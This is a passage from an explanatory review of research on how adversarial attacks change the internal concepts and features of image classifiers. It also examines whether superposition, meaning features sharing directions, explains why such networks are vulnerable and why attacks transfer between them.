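| AlexNet | 17.2% | 10.2% | 13.3% | 12.1% |
| AlexNet, adversarially trained | 16.4% | 11.3% | 20.7% | 18.8% |
| VGG-16 | 34.6% | 6.4% | 11.9% | 2.9% |
| VGG-16, adversarially trained | 30.9% | 17.4% | 18.0% | 14.1% |
| ResNet-18 | 33.8% | 6.1% | 12.7% | 4.3% |
| ResNet-18, adversarially trained | 33.8% | 6.8% | 21.3% | 15.0% |

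In the ordinary VGG-16 and ResNet-18, more than four fifths of the object neurons stopped matching an object when the images were attacked. Dong and colleagues report that adversarial training made the neurons more consistent. It clearly did so for textures, but for objects it helped VGG-16 and made almost no difference to ResNet-18, even though ResNet-18 had become much harder to fool with a one-step attack.

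### From "red belly" to "white belly"

The photographs that activate a neuron most strongly are open to interpretation, so other researchers used properties that people had written down beforehand. In *Interpreting Adversarial Examples with Attributes*, Gulshad, Metzen and colleagues (2019) used image collections in which every class has a list of attributes. One collection covers 200 species of bird and lists 312 attributes for each, such as the colour of the belly or the length of the wing.

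A trained matrix $W$ converts the features that a ResNet-152 computes for a picture into attribute values. A second classifier then picks the class whose list of attribute values is nearest to the predicted ones. For a clean photograph of a painted bunting, the predicted attributes included "red belly" and "blue head". After an attack made the network classify the photograph as a herring gull, they included "white belly" and "white head", which a herring gull does have.

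Saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that mattered most to a network's answer, could miss an attack's effect on the concepts read inside the network. In one example, an attack caused a network to classify a red-winged blackbird as a red-faced cormorant. The saliency maps from before and after the attack looked much alike, but the value of the attribute "orange wing" had fallen and that of "red head" had risen.

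In *Understanding Misclassifications by Attributes*, Gulshad, Akata and colleagues (2019) measured how far an attack moved the predicted attributes, and compared this with the distance between the official attribute lists for the right and wrong classes. On a dataset of 50 kinds of animal, the predicted attributes moved less than the distance between the lists, so they had shifted towards the wrong class without reaching it. For the birds, the two distances were similar.

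They also ran a separate object detector on the attacked pictures to locate the attributes and draw boxes around them. It found attributes that both species share, such as "long tail", but not those that belong only to the wrong species. In one case it found none of the attributes derived from the fooled network's features. The attack was not aimed at the detector, which apparently still responded to the bird actually in the picture, so the white belly appeared only in the features of the attacked network.

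The attribute reader may not have learned to detect individual attributes, because the lists it was trained on describe classes, not photographs. Every painted bunting in the training set is therefore listed with the same belly. A matrix trained on these lists could learn to recognise evidence for a species and output that species' list. "White belly" would then be another label for "herring gull" and would explain nothing.

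The accuracies suggest that this account is incomplete. At $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the ordinary classifier's accuracy on birds fell from 81% to 31%, while the accuracy of classification by attributes fell only about 20 points from 76.9%. So for at least a quarter of the photographs, the attributes still pointed to the right species although the network's own answer was wrong. Gulshad and colleagues' explanation is that bird species share many attributes, so an attack must change a lot of them to change the species they indicate. The difference may also arise because they attacked only the ordinary classifier, which weighs the same features differently.

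Either way, these photographs are evidence against the simple explanation that the network answered "gull" because the belly attribute had changed to white. The network misclassified them even though the attributes, taken together, still described the correct bird.

### Where in the network the change appears

Dong and Gulshad and their colleagues looked mostly at late layers. The example of the lemon that becomes a tomato comes from an experiment that compared layers, using linear probes on a classifier built from CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with text. The experimenters labelled about 2,600 training photographs of 36 kinds of fruit and vegetable by colour, shape and background. They trained a separate probe for each concept at each of the 12 layers, and read the probes after each step of a PGD attack.

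As the attack turned the lemon into a tomato, the "ovaloid" reading in the last layer gradually fell and the "sphere" reading rose. The "sphere" reading did not change in the first or middle layer. The opposite attack, from tomato to lemon, made the "sphere" reading disappear from the last layer. When the target was a banana, the "yellow" reading did not change in any of the three layers.

The banana case shows that the attack doesn't change every concept at once, since the reading for yellow, a colour the two fruits share, stayed high. It does not show that the network uses yellow to recognise bananas. The reading would also have stayed high if it only tracked the network's answer, because that answer was a yellow fruit throughout.

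The "sphere" readings may have stayed flat in early layers because the probes there were poor, since even on clean pictures the "sphere" probes worked better in later layers. The colour probes worked about equally well at every depth, so tracking "red" and "yellow" from layer to layer as the attack changes the classification from lemon to tomato would be a fairer test of where the change starts.

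The experimenters proposed using such mismatches to detect attacks. A concept would be suspicious if it were absent in the first layer but certain in the last, or if it appeared and then disappeared. In one of their examples, a concept's reading rose from 0.35 at layer 4 to 0.8 at layer 8, then fell to zero by layer 10. They described the idea as early-stage and not fully supported.

They were also not confident that each probe measured its concept rather than a correlated one. The labels for "pulp" and "orange or lemon", for instance, were nearly identical. They suspected that the late appearance of "sphere" might be an artefact of the labelling. The method also requires someone to choose the right concepts beforehand. They had not tried it on attacks like Nakkiran's, which carry no useful pattern.

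A much larger study, which used no labels, found the same growth with depth. In *The Anatomy of Adversarial Attacks*, Georgii Mikriukov and three co-workers attacked VGG-11, SqueezeNet, MobileNet, ResNet18 and ResNet50, all trained on ImageNet. They chose 50 photographs from each of eight classes (four vehicles, two animals and two fruits) and tried to make the networks classify each photograph as each of the other seven classes. Three gradient-based attacks on the five networks produced 42,000 attacked images. They also pasted ready-made adversarial patches targeting "banana" onto the 400 clean photographs.

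The three gradient attacks were PGD, the closely related basic iterative method (BIM), and Carlini and Wagner's attack, which searches for the smallest perturbation that causes a misclassification.

The cosine similarity between each picture's activation and that of its attacked version fell faster and faster with depth, in every network and for every attack. Under PGD and BIM, it dropped nearly to 0.2 in the final layers of ResNet50 and MobileNet. The Carlini–Wagner attack usually changed the activations less. The patches disturbed the early layers about as much as PGD did, but their effect then grew more slowly with depth.

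The two pictures are nearly identical but produce different answers, so the difference between them has to grow somewhere in the network. The growth also accelerates, which is more informative because it suggests that each layer magnifies the difference it receives from the layer before.

It is hard to judge how low 0.2 is without knowing how similar two unrelated photographs are at the same layer. Dong and colleagues included such a comparison in their earlier measurements. In ResNet-18, an attacked photograph was on average 1.34 times as far from real photographs of its own class as those were from one another. Its distance to photographs of the target class was 0.76 times the usual distance between the two classes, so the attack had moved it away from its own class and part of the way towards the target. After their adversarial training, the first ratio was 0.98, which means an attacked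 photograph was about as close to real photographs of its class as those were to one another.

### Letting an algorithm find the components

Cosine similarity measures how much an activation changed but not what changed. To find out, Mikriukov and co-workers used matrix factorisation, which splits activations into recurring parts.

In a convolutional network, a layer's activation is a grid laid over the picture, with a list of $c$ numbers at each position. Stack the lists from every position of every picture, and the result is a matrix $A$ with $c$ columns. One then chooses a small number $k$ and solves

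$$\min_{W, M} \|A - WM\|.$$

Each of the $k$ rows of $M$ is a component, a direction in activation space. Each row of $W$ gives the amount of each component at one position. For example, if the components were $(1, 3, 0)$ and $(0, 0, 1)$, the activation $(2, 6, 1)$ at a position would be twice the first component plus the second.

The problem has many solutions unless one adds a condition. Principal component analysis (PCA) looks for the directions along which the activations vary most. Non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) forbids negative numbers in $W$ and $M$, so components cannot cancel each other. People usually find NMF components easier to interpret than PCA components. To name a component, they highlight the regions of the photographs where it is strong and look for what those regions share.

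Researchers factorised the activations of a late ResNet18 layer for photographs of fire trucks and found components they could label, such as "windshield" and "cabin bottom". They then did the same for these photographs after an attack targeting the class "taxi". "Windshield" still appeared but highlighted different areas, and "cabin bottom" fell from first to third in importance. Under the BIM attack, a new component appeared that nobody could interpret.

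They extended this to all the networks by pairing each component from the clean pictures with the most similar component from the attacked ones. Components counted as similar if they highlighted overlapping regions. If the similarity of the best pairing fell below a threshold, they recorded a changed concept. BIM and PGD changed about the same number of concepts, and the Carlini–Wagner attack changed the fewest in every network. Sometimes it changed none, although the importance of the components still shifted.

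These counts would be easier to trust with a baseline. The algorithm starts from scratch on the attacked pictures, and it probably wouldn't find exactly the same components even in two batches of clean pictures of fire trucks, so some of the "changed concepts" may come from the method. But this variation doesn't explain why the gentlest attack consistently produced the fewest changed concepts, so the ranking of the attacks is more reliable than the counts.

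### Counting active features

A factorisation with only a handful of components can describe only broad changes. A sparse autoencoder has thousands of directions and uses few of them for any one image. Gorton and Lewis trained autoencoders on several stages of a ResNet18 and counted how many features were active on clean and attacked images. The table gives averages over 100,000 images per condition.

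| Stage | Clean | One-step attack | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| First convolution | 36.0 | 46.2 | 40.4 |
| Stage 1 | 32.9 | 42.4 | 42.1 |
| Stage 2 | 61.6 | 67.6 | 75.9 |
| Stage 3 | 72.8 | 75.0 | 101.5 |
| Stage 4 | 126.0 | 128.1 | 351.4 |

The one-step attack activates more features than PGD at the start of the network, but its effect has almost vanished by the last stage. PGD's effect grows through the network, and the last stage has 2.8 times as many active features as it does on clean pictures. An explanation that mentions only "oval" and "sphere" leaves out most of these changes.

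Gorton and Lewis attribute the increase to interference between features that share directions, which would let an attack move many of them at once. The increase could also come from the autoencoder. An autoencoder trained on clean pictures learns to describe clean activations with few directions, but it may need hundreds to approximate an activation unlike those, whether or not the network treats them as separate features. The count would then measure how unusual the activation is. The small effect of the one-step attack in the last stage fits both explanations.

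Random noise is a good control because it also alters the picture but rarely changes the answer. Stevinson and colleagues included it in an appendix on a larger network, a 12-layer version of CLIP. They used existing autoencoders that describe its 768-dimensional activations with a dictionary of 49,152 features. For 10,000 pairs of original and successfully attacked pictures, with $\varepsilon = 0.02$, they compared the number and average strength of the active features and measured how much the two sets of features overlapped. They call the analysis preliminary and do not name any of the features.

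Before comparing anything, they checked that the autoencoder could represent an attack. An autoencoder never reproduces an activation perfectly, and if the attack lay mainly in the part it leaves out, the autoencoder's features would have little to do with the network's error. So they replaced the activation at one layer with the autoencoder's reconstruction, ran the remaining layers, and measured the network's accuracy.

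| Input | No autoencoder | Layer 2 | Layer 5 | Layer 8 | Layer 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 100% | 99% | 99% | 99% | 86% |
| Attacked | 0% | 2% | 1% | 1% | 11% |
| Random noise | 98% | 98% | 98% | 98% | 85% |

At the first three of these layers, the attack still works after the autoencoder's reconstruction, which also preserves the correct answers on clean inputs. At layer 11, the reconstruction removes a little of the attack but also spoils 14% of the clean answers. The dictionary's features therefore contain most of whatever makes the attack work. This is encouraging for explaining attacks through these features, though many features may be involved and they may not match concepts we can name.

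### Whether the changed concepts cause the error

When an attack fools a network, the activations in its late layers have to change, so a changed concept reading there may be a result of the error and not its cause. To tell which it is, researchers have to change the activations directly.

Dong and colleagues deleted single neurons and measured how much the prediction changed. In one example, a network classified an attacked photograph of a bulbul, a songbird, as a moving van. One of the neurons whose removal changed the prediction most responded to birds. This can alert a person that something is wrong, since birds are poor evidence for a van. But the measure records only the size of the change, so a neuron that supports the wrong answer and one that counts against it can both score highly, as Dong and colleagues point out.

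Mikriukov and co-workers came closer with a second use of factorisation. This time they split up the change in the activation,

$$\tilde\delta = h(x+\delta) - h(x).$$

They first asked how many directions the change needs. Under PGD, half the variance of $\tilde\delta$ in ResNet50's late layer, which has 2,048 channels, lay in 2.7% of the PCA components, or about 55 directions. In ResNet18's late layer, which has 512 channels, it lay in 11.5%, or about 59. The paper describes these as a few meaningful directions. Reaching 90% of the variance took about 485 directions in ResNet50 and 298 in ResNet18, more than half of ResNet18's total, so the perturbation is concentrated in some directions but not confined to them.

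Next they extracted three NMF components from $\tilde\delta$ for each attack and each pair of classes. Different attacks shared components. For example, when zebra images were attacked towards "banana" in ResNet18, one component from each of the four attacks pointed in much the same direction. The patch attack's components were the most distinct overall.

The starting class mattered little. When the components of every gradient attack aimed at "taxi" in ResNet50 were pooled, two large clusters appeared. Each had about 20 members, so it could hold nearly one component from each of the 21 combinations of starting class and attack. Both clusters included attacks that started from vehicles, animals and fruit. The attacks seem to use much the same change to make the network classify a zebra or an orange as a taxi.

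To test what the components do, they took the activation of a clean picture and moved it gradually along one component $m$, never further than the attack itself had moved it in that direction:

$$h(x) + \gamma\,(\tilde\delta \cdot m)\,m, \qquad 0 \le \gamma \le 1.$$

The rest of the network then computed its answer as usual. In every case shown, at least one component raised the network's confidence in the target class and lowered its confidence in the original one, though more slowly than the full perturbation did. Typically the two most prominent components had this effect. The third often strengthened the original class instead, so pushing along a component of the attack does not always move the network toward the target class.

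This evidence is causal, but it concerns directions that nobody has named. A direction late in the network that leads to "taxi" from any starting point may be little more than the network's representation of the class "taxi", so finding that an attack aimed at "taxi" activates it would explain little.

The method also discards the negative entries of $\tilde\delta$, which represent what the attack suppressed. NMF accepts no negative numbers, so the researchers set these entries to zero before factorising. This would remove changes such as the fading of "ovaloid" in the lemon, along with most traces of the class an attack started from. That may partly explain the finding that the starting class hardly matters. The researchers mention the lost information and report that PCA, which keeps the negative entries, gave similar though weaker results when they moved activations along its components.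 However, they compared the directions of different attacks only with NMF.

These studies did not test the named concepts this way. None of them moved the clean lemon image's activation along the "sphere" direction to see whether the answer became "tomato". The lemon study lists a similar experiment, building attacks out of the probe directions, as future work.

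## Interference between features that share directions

When an attack succeeds, many feature readings in a network's late layers change together, including some with no obvious connection to the picture or the target class. Superposition would explain this. A layer that stores more features than it has dimensions has to let their directions overlap, so activating one feature also shifts the readings of others. An attacker can use the same overlaps to shift one chosen reading by slightly changing many other features.

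In small artificial networks, researchers can switch interference between features on and off, and it clearly produces adversarial examples. It is much less certain that interference is the main reason ordinary image classifiers are easy to fool.

### Storing more features than there is room for

A space with $m$ dimensions can hold only $m$ directions at right angles to one another, but networks often have to distinguish more than $m$ things. Stevinson and colleagues point out that ResNet-18 computes scores for 1,000 classes from 512 numbers. The language model Llama 3 8B scores more than 128,000 vocabulary entries from 4,096 numbers.

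Suppose the activation is a sum of features, $h = \sum_i a_i v_i$, where every direction $v_i$ has length one. Projecting $h$ onto the direction of feature $j$ gives

$$v_j^\top h = a_j + \sum_{i \neq j} a_i \,(v_j^\top v_i).$$

The first term is the feature's own activation. The sum is the interference, to which every other active feature contributes in proportion to its overlap with feature $j$. The overlap $v_j^\top v_i$ is 0 for directions at right angles, 1 for identical directions and −1 for opposite ones.

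On natural inputs, the interference usually stays small because features are sparse. Any one photograph shows only a few of the things a network can recognise, so most of the $a_i$ are zero. The network can also remove weak readings by subtracting a small amount from each one and then applying a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero.

Neither protection works well against an attacker, who can activate many overlapping features at once and choose the signs so that their contributions add up. If 100 features each overlap with "sphere" by 0.1, raising each of them by 0.05 adds 0.005 per feature to "sphere", or 0.5 in total. That could be enough to exceed a threshold that removes ordinary interference. Gorton and Lewis suggest that the effect compounds with depth, since the false activations in one layer become the input to the next.

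A short calculation shows how much crowding helps. If the attacker can spread a change of length $\eta$ over the features, the most it can add to reading $j$ is

$$\eta \sqrt{\sum_i (v_j^\top v_i)^2}.$$

The sum includes feature $j$ itself, which contributes 1. When $n$ directions are spread evenly over $m$ dimensions, the sum equals $n/m$. With 100 features in 20 dimensions, the same budget therefore moves a reading $\sqrt{5} \approx 2.2$ times as far as it would without overlap. Goodfellow and colleagues earlier made the same linear argument about many small contributions, using pixels instead of features.

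### The best attack on a linear network

Stevinson and colleagues derive the best attack for a network with two linear layers. The encoder $W_e$ maps the input $x$ to a low-dimensional activation, $h = W_e x$. Each class $c$ has a readout direction $w_c$ and a score $z_c = w_c^\top h$.

An attacker who wants to turn class $j$ into class $k$ has to raise the margin $z_k - z_j$. Adding $\delta$ to the input adds $W_e\delta$ to the activation, so the margin grows by

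$$(w_k - w_j)^\top W_e\, \delta = \delta^\top W_e^\top (w_k - w_j).$$

This is the dot product of $\delta$ with a fixed vector, $g = W_e^\top(w_k - w_j)$. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a perturbation of length $\varepsilon$ can add at most $\varepsilon\|g\|$, and it does so only when it points along $g$. The best attack is therefore

$$\delta \propto W_e^\top (w_k - w_j).$$

For a single input $i$, the change is proportional to $v_i^\top(w_k - w_j)$, where $v_i$ is now the column of $W_e$ that maps that input into the activation. The attacker should raise every input whose direction overlaps more with class $k$ than with class $j$, and lower every input whose direction overlaps more with class $j$, whether or not the input has anything to do with either class.

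In this example, there are five classes, each with one input that gives the evidence for it. The correct answer is the class with the most evidence. The network has only two dimensions, so it arranges the five directions as a regular pentagon, with $v_c = w_c = (\cos 72°c,\ \sin 72°c)$. Neighbouring classes overlap by 0.31 and other pairs by −0.81. The table shows the calculation for an attack from class 0 to class 1 with a perturbation of length 0.1.

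| Class | Overlap with class 1 | Overlap with class 0 | Difference | Input before | Input after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.31 | 1 | −0.69 | 1 | 0.963 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.31 | 0.69 | 0.8 | 0.837 |
| 2 | 0.31 | −0.81 | 1.12 | 0.1 | 0.160 |
| 3 | −0.81 | −0.81 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | −0.81 | 0.31 | −1.12 | 0.1 | 0.040 |

The largest changes fall on classes 2 and 4, which are irrelevant to the question the network has to answer. Before the attack, the margin $z_1 - z_0$ is −0.138, and the network correctly answers class 0. The vector of differences has length 1.86, so the perturbation adds 0.186, which raises the margin to 0.048 and changes the answer to class 1. Class 0 still has the most evidence, 0.963 against 0.837.

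Almost three quarters of the gain comes from the two unrelated classes. An attacker who could change only the inputs for classes 0 and 1 would add at most 0.098, which is too little for the attack to succeed.

With five dimensions, the network could give every class its own direction at right angles to the rest. The margin would then be $x_1 - x_0 = -0.2$, and the best perturbation of length 0.1 would add 0.141, which is too little to change the answer. A larger perturbation could change it, but only by giving class 1 more evidence than class 0, and then the new answer would be correct.

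The pentagon network also makes mistakes without an attacker. For the input (1, 0.9, 0.2, 0, 0) its margin is 0.155, so it outputs class 1 although class 0 has the most evidence. Sparse data seldom contain such combinations, but an attacker tries to produce them.

The example also suggests that naming the concepts an attack changes may not be enough to explain it. Every input in the example has a name, so we can list exactly what the attack changed: slightly more of class 2 and slightly less of class 4. But the list makes no sense unless we know how the directions overlap. An attack on a photograph could likewise change only concepts we can name and still look like nonsense, if those concepts were connected only by the overlap of their directions in the network.

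### Small networks with adjustable crowding

Elhage, Hume and colleagues first linked superposition to adversarial attacks in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022). They trained small networks to pass a list of features through a narrow layer and then reconstruct it. The sparser the features, the more of them a network stored, because they rarely interfered with one another. As superposition formed, the networks became more than three times as vulnerable to perturbations of up to a tenth of the average input's length, according to the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026).

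Gorton and Lewis extended the experiment with 100 features and 20 dimensions. Their networks compute

$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top h + b),$$

and training minimises the squared difference between $x'$ and $x$. They trained 30 networks on data that ranged from every feature being active in every input to each being active only a tenth of the time. Their attack added a little noise and then took one gradient step, again with a tenth of the average input's length. The sparser the data, the more features the networks stored and the more vulnerable they were.

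The one exception was a drop in vulnerability at the point where features paired up in opposite directions. Activating one member of such a pair pushes the other's reading below zero, and the ReLU sets it to zero. So whether an overlap is harmful depends on its sign and on what the network does with the reading afterwards.

Gorton and Lewis then reversed the experiment by training networks on a mixture of clean and attacked inputs. At the same sparsity, these networks stored fewer features per dimension than ordinary networks. In the pair they examined closely, the network trained on attacks had about half the average interference of the ordinary one. Many of the networks trained on attacks were also more robust than expected from their number of features, and Gorton and Lewis suspect that some arrangements of directions are less vulnerable to attack than others.

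They measured superposition as features per dimension, $\|W\|_F^2 / m$, the sum of all squared weights divided by the number of dimensions. This works because a stored feature's column in $W$ has a length of about one and an ignored feature's is close to zero, so the sum roughly counts the stored features. The measure can mislead in other models. For example, in a ReLU classifier without biases, doubling a layer's weights quadruples the measure but leaves the predicted class unchanged.

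The objection has little force against the toy networks themselves, because the same matrix writes and reads the features. Doubling $W$ would quadruple $W^\top W x$ and ruin the reconstruction, so training fixes the scale. There is also a version that does not depend on scale, which Shi and colleagues call feature capacity:

$$C_i = \frac{\|w_i\|^4}{\sum_j (w_i^\top w_j)^2}.$$

A feature's dimensionality is the fraction of a dimension that it has to itself. When the features for five classes form a pentagon in two dimensions, each has a dimensionality of 0.4, and together they add up to the two dimensions available.

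A more serious worry is confounding, because a network with superposition might be vulnerable due to the number of features it stores and not their overlap. A toy network without superposition stores roughly 20 of the 100 features and ignores the rest, so an attacker gains nothing by changing the other 80 inputs. In a network that stores all 100, the attacker has more inputs to exploit.

### Separating crowding from the number of features

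The synthetic experiments by Stevinson and colleagues partly answer this. In their task, every input is evidence for one class, and the correct answer is the class whose inputs have the largest sum. Because this rule is explicit, they can recompute the correct answer after an attack instead of assuming, as researchers do with photographs, that a small change doesn't affect it.

The trained networks had 6 classes in 2 dimensions, 30 classes in 10 dimensions, and 90 classes in 30 dimensions. The perturbations that PGD found had average cosine similarities of 0.97, 0.96 and 0.92, respectively, with those predicted by the formula, while random directions averaged zero. Adding a ReLU to the output hardly changed these similarities. An attack that estimates the gradient from the network's outputs reached a similarity of 0.79 on the largest network, and one that searches without gradients reached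 0.55.

These similarities are weaker evidence for superposition than they look. The formula is the gradient of the margin in any linear network, whether or not the directions overlap. PGD follows gradients, so its results should agree with the formula in either case. Shi and colleagues also caution that the formula alone does not show that superposition causes the vulnerability.

The interventions are more informative. When the networks had as many dimensions as classes, they learned directions at right angles to each other, and all 1,000 attempted attacks failed. When Stevinson and colleagues forced one class to stay at right angles to all the others, attacks among the remaining classes did not change that class's inputs. They also varied crowding and width separately and measured accuracy under attack.

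| Width of the network | 1 class per dimension | 2 per dimension | 3 per dimension | 4 per dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 dimensions | 98.7% | 75.8% | 31.0% | 11.1% |
| 5 dimensions | 92.0% | 87.2% | 59.0% | 33.5% |

(With one class per dimension the accuracy is below 100% probably because some perturbations change the correct answer itself, which this measure counts as an error.)

Under attack, the network kept 87.2% accuracy with ten classes in five dimensions, but only 11.1% with eight classes in two dimensions. The attack did far more damage in the case with fewer classes, so the number of features cannot explain the vulnerability by itself. However, the comparison does not separate the effect of crowding from the effect of having few dimensions, because adding dimensions is the only way to reduce crowding when the number of classes is fixed.

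Narrowness alone doesn't determine an attack either. In a two-dimensional example with three classes, the first two lie along $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$. If the third lies along $(1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$, an attack from the first class to the second doesn't change the third class's input. If it lies along $(1, -1)/\sqrt{2}$, the same attack changes the third class's input more than any other. The two networks have the same number of dimensions and classes, and differ only in how the class directions are arranged.

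### Why attacks transfer

The same reasoning gives an account of transfer. Suppose a second network has all the directions of the first, but rotated by an orthogonal matrix $Q$. Its weights look completely different. Its best attack is

$$(QW_e)^\top (Qw_k - Qw_j) = W_e^\top Q^\top Q\,(w_k - w_j) = W_e^\top (w_k - w_j),$$

which is the same as before, because $Q^\top Q$ is the identity. What two networks need to share is the pattern of overlaps.

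Stevinson and colleagues argue that the data shape this pattern. Features that are often active together cause the most interference, so training tends to arrange them to interfere with each other as little as possible. If the features are independent, many arrangements work equally well, and training arrives at one of them by chance.

They tested this by training ten networks, differing only in their random starting point, on each of three kinds of data. The inputs were either all independent, grouped into pairs of classes that were active together, or arranged in a ring of classes where neighbours tended to be active together. For six classes in two dimensions, the average correlation between two networks' overlap patterns was 0.18 for independent inputs, 0.47 for pairs and 0.92 for the ring. Attacks transferred 5%, 33% and 98% of the time, respectively.

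The 5% figure is perhaps the most interesting. Ilyas and colleagues attributed transfer to networks learning the same fragile patterns from similar data. In this task, all the networks learn the same rule from the same evidence, but an attack on one almost never fools another unless the data also favour the same arrangement of features. Relying on the same patterns is evidently not enough for transfer, at least in networks this small.

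Image classifiers trained from different starting points seem to arrange their class directions in much the same way. Stevinson and colleagues compared the overlaps between class directions across such networks and found correlations of 0.80 to 0.99. Similar classes, such as cats and dogs, had directions close together.

They found an exception when they started from a network already trained on millions of photographs. After further training on CIFAR-10, its accuracy was close to 100%, and its class directions were evenly spaced but in a different order each time. Attacks on the last layer's geometry should then transfer poorly between such networks. Testing this would separate the effect of shared geometry from that of shared data.

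### Image classifiers with a narrow last layer

Nobody knows all the features of a network that classifies photographs, so Stevinson and colleagues look only at the final step, where the network computes its class scores. The weights there give one direction for each class, which means the overlaps between these directions are known exactly.

They used vision transformers, networks that cut a picture into patches and exchange information between them over many layers. Just before the class scores they inserted a bottleneck, a layer with as few as two dimensions. For every successful attack from a source class $s$ to a target class $t$, they then compared two lists. One gives the push that the perturbation exerts on each class score, calculated from the gradients at the original picture. The other comes from the weights alone and contains

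$$w_c^\top (w_t - w_s)$$

for each class $c$. They left out the source and target classes, which would have agreed anyway, and computed the correlation over the rest. In one example, an attack that turned a truck into a car also lowered the score for "horse" and raised the one for "ship", as the overlaps predicted.

The table gives the results for the ten classes of CIFAR-10, with pixel changes of at most 2/255. "Corrupted" pictures have blur, noise, weather effects or other damage not designed to fool the network.

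| Dimensions in the bottleneck | Correlation | Accuracy, clean | Accuracy, attacked | Accuracy, corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.89 | 57.6% | 11.5% | 50.2% |
| 3 | 0.81 | 78.2% | 12.9% | 66.5% |
| 5 | 0.59 | 87.5% | 13.4% | 74.8% |
| 10 | 0.16 | 89.1% | 13.8% | 77.2% |

The correlation fell from 0.89 to 0.16 as the bottleneck widened to one dimension per class. In a ResNet-50, it fell from 0.80 to 0.33 while clean accuracy stayed above 94%, so poor accuracy in the narrow networks does not explain the trend. On CIFAR-100, it fell from 0.61 to 0.34.

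Stevinson and colleagues predicted this fall, since an attack has few side effects to forecast when there is little overlap. But the high value at the narrow end is partly arithmetic. When all ten scores depend on two numbers, any move from "truck" to "car" has to shift the other eight in a more or less fixed pattern. The correlation shows that attacks have the side effects one would expect from the overlaps, but not that those side effects help the attack succeed.

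The column for attacked pictures is harder to reconcile with the theory. Stevinson and colleagues use it to argue that the narrow networks are not just weaker in general, because accuracy on corrupted pictures follows clean accuracy and accuracy under attack doesn't. That argument seems fair. But removing the compression stopped every attack in the synthetic task, while here it raised accuracy under attack by 2.3 points. The share of correctly classified pictures that stayed correct under attack fell from roughly 20% with two dimensions to 15% with ten.

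So the overlap between class directions cannot be the main reason the wide network is easy to fool. The cause might still be interference in earlier layers, which the bottleneck does not change. The attack may also have been too strong to reveal a difference, and testing with a smaller limit on the pixel changes would help to settle that.

Huang and others reported in 2022 that deep, narrow networks were more robust than shallow, wide ones of comparable size and performance. Like the other evidence on narrow layers, this is awkward for the view that crowding features together makes networks less robust, because one might expect narrow layers to be more crowded. But a deep network with the same features and the same total number of neurons need not be more crowded overall if each layer carries only some of the features. If every layer has to carry all of them at once, narrower layers must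 pack them more densely. The number of neurons alone doesn't show which case applies.

Training can also create a bottleneck that nobody designed. Weight decay, a common training penalty that pulls weights towards zero, tends to confine activations to fewer dimensions. Stevinson and colleagues removed the designed bottleneck, leaving 384 dimensions, and counted the principal components needed to cover 95% of the variation in the activations.

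| Weight decay | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effective dimensions | 29 | 12 | 10 | 9 | 8 | 6 |
| Correlation | 0.14 | 0.27 | 0.40 | 0.68 | 0.79 | 0.79 |

They conclude that standard regularisation may inadvertently make networks vulnerable, but the table supports a weaker claim. At the weight decay used in the bottleneck experiments, 0.1, the correlation is only 0.14. It becomes strong when the weight decay is seven times as high. The correlation again describes the shape of the attacks, not how often they succeed.

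### Whether robust networks store fewer features

Gorton and Lewis acknowledge that nobody can set the amount of superposition throughout an ordinary network, so they varied robustness and looked for an effect on superposition. They trained sparse autoencoders on the activations of four ResNet18s that other researchers had trained on ImageNet, one without attacks and three against attacks of increasing size. With the number of active features fixed at 8, 16 or 32, the autoencoders reconstructed the activations of the more robust networks more accurately.

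Gorton and Lewis take the lower reconstruction error as a sign of less superposition, because a layer with fewer features is easier for an autoencoder to reconstruct. They write that they have no other hypothesis for the lower error. Adversarial training might also lower it by confining the activations to fewer effective dimensions, which would make them easier to reconstruct. In the weight-decay experiment, fewer effective dimensions went with more interference, so a lower reconstruction error might accompany either an increase or a decrease in interference.

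A different measure gave a different answer. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, also start from a sparse autoencoder, but they calculate each feature's share $p_i$ of the total activation and then an effective number of features,

$$F = \exp\left(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\right).$$

Four equally active features give $F = 4$. If one accounts for 97% of the activation and the others for 1% each, $F$ is about 1.2. Dividing $F$ by the number of neurons gives the degree of superposition.

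They trained several kinds of networks against PGD attacks on handwritten digits, pictures of clothing and CIFAR-10. They reasoned that if superposition made networks vulnerable, adversarial training should always reduce it. But the effect depended on how hard the task was for the network. The effective number of features rose to as much as double with two classes and fell by up to 60% with ten. Narrow networks lost features and wide ones gained them. In a ResNet-18 of normal width, the number of features fell by up to half in the early layers and rose up to fourfold in the late layers. The rise disappeared when the network was a quarter as wide.

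Bereska and colleagues conclude that this contradicts the simple hypothesis, and it does contradict the prediction that adversarial training always lowers superposition. But $F$ counts how many features share a layer, and measures little about how their directions overlap or which overlaps do harm. Experiments on toy networks had already shown that the arrangement of features matters, so a wide network might add features in arrangements that are hard to exploit. If this explanation is used to defend the hypothesis, a feature count can't confirm the hypothesis either. Testing it would require measuring the overlaps themselves in a robust network, and every such measurement so far depends on how well an autoencoder recovers the features.

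### Interference and non-robust features

The two main accounts of adversarial examples may describe the same phenomenon at different levels. Ilyas and colleagues describe which patterns in the data a network relies on, and the superposition account describes how the network stores them. Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, tries to connect the two using Gorton and Lewis's toy networks. Elimadi made 30 of the 100 features strong (values up to 6) and the other 70 weak (values up to 0.2), and treated the weak ones as non-robust.

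Adversarial training dropped exactly the 70 weak features at each of four levels of sparsity. Ordinary training dropped none at the two highest levels. Elimadi infers that adversarial training drops the fragile features first, and that superposition falls because fewer features remain.

The set-up nearly guarantees this result. The attacker's budget is a tenth of the average input's length, or roughly 1 here, which is about five times the largest value a weak feature can take. An attacker can therefore add or erase any weak feature, so ignoring them all would help a network under attack even if no two directions overlapped. If ordinary networks behave similarly, superposition falls after adversarial training as a side effect of dropping fragile patterns, and the fall doesn't show that overlap made the network vulnerable.

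The accounts disagree about what a perturbation contains. According to Ilyas and colleagues, it contains real evidence for the target class. In the pentagon, most of the perturbation is evidence about classes 2 and 4, which the network wrongly treats as evidence for class 1 because the network has only two dimensions. Stevinson and colleagues therefore hold that the same feature can be robust in one network and fragile in another, depending on its direction.

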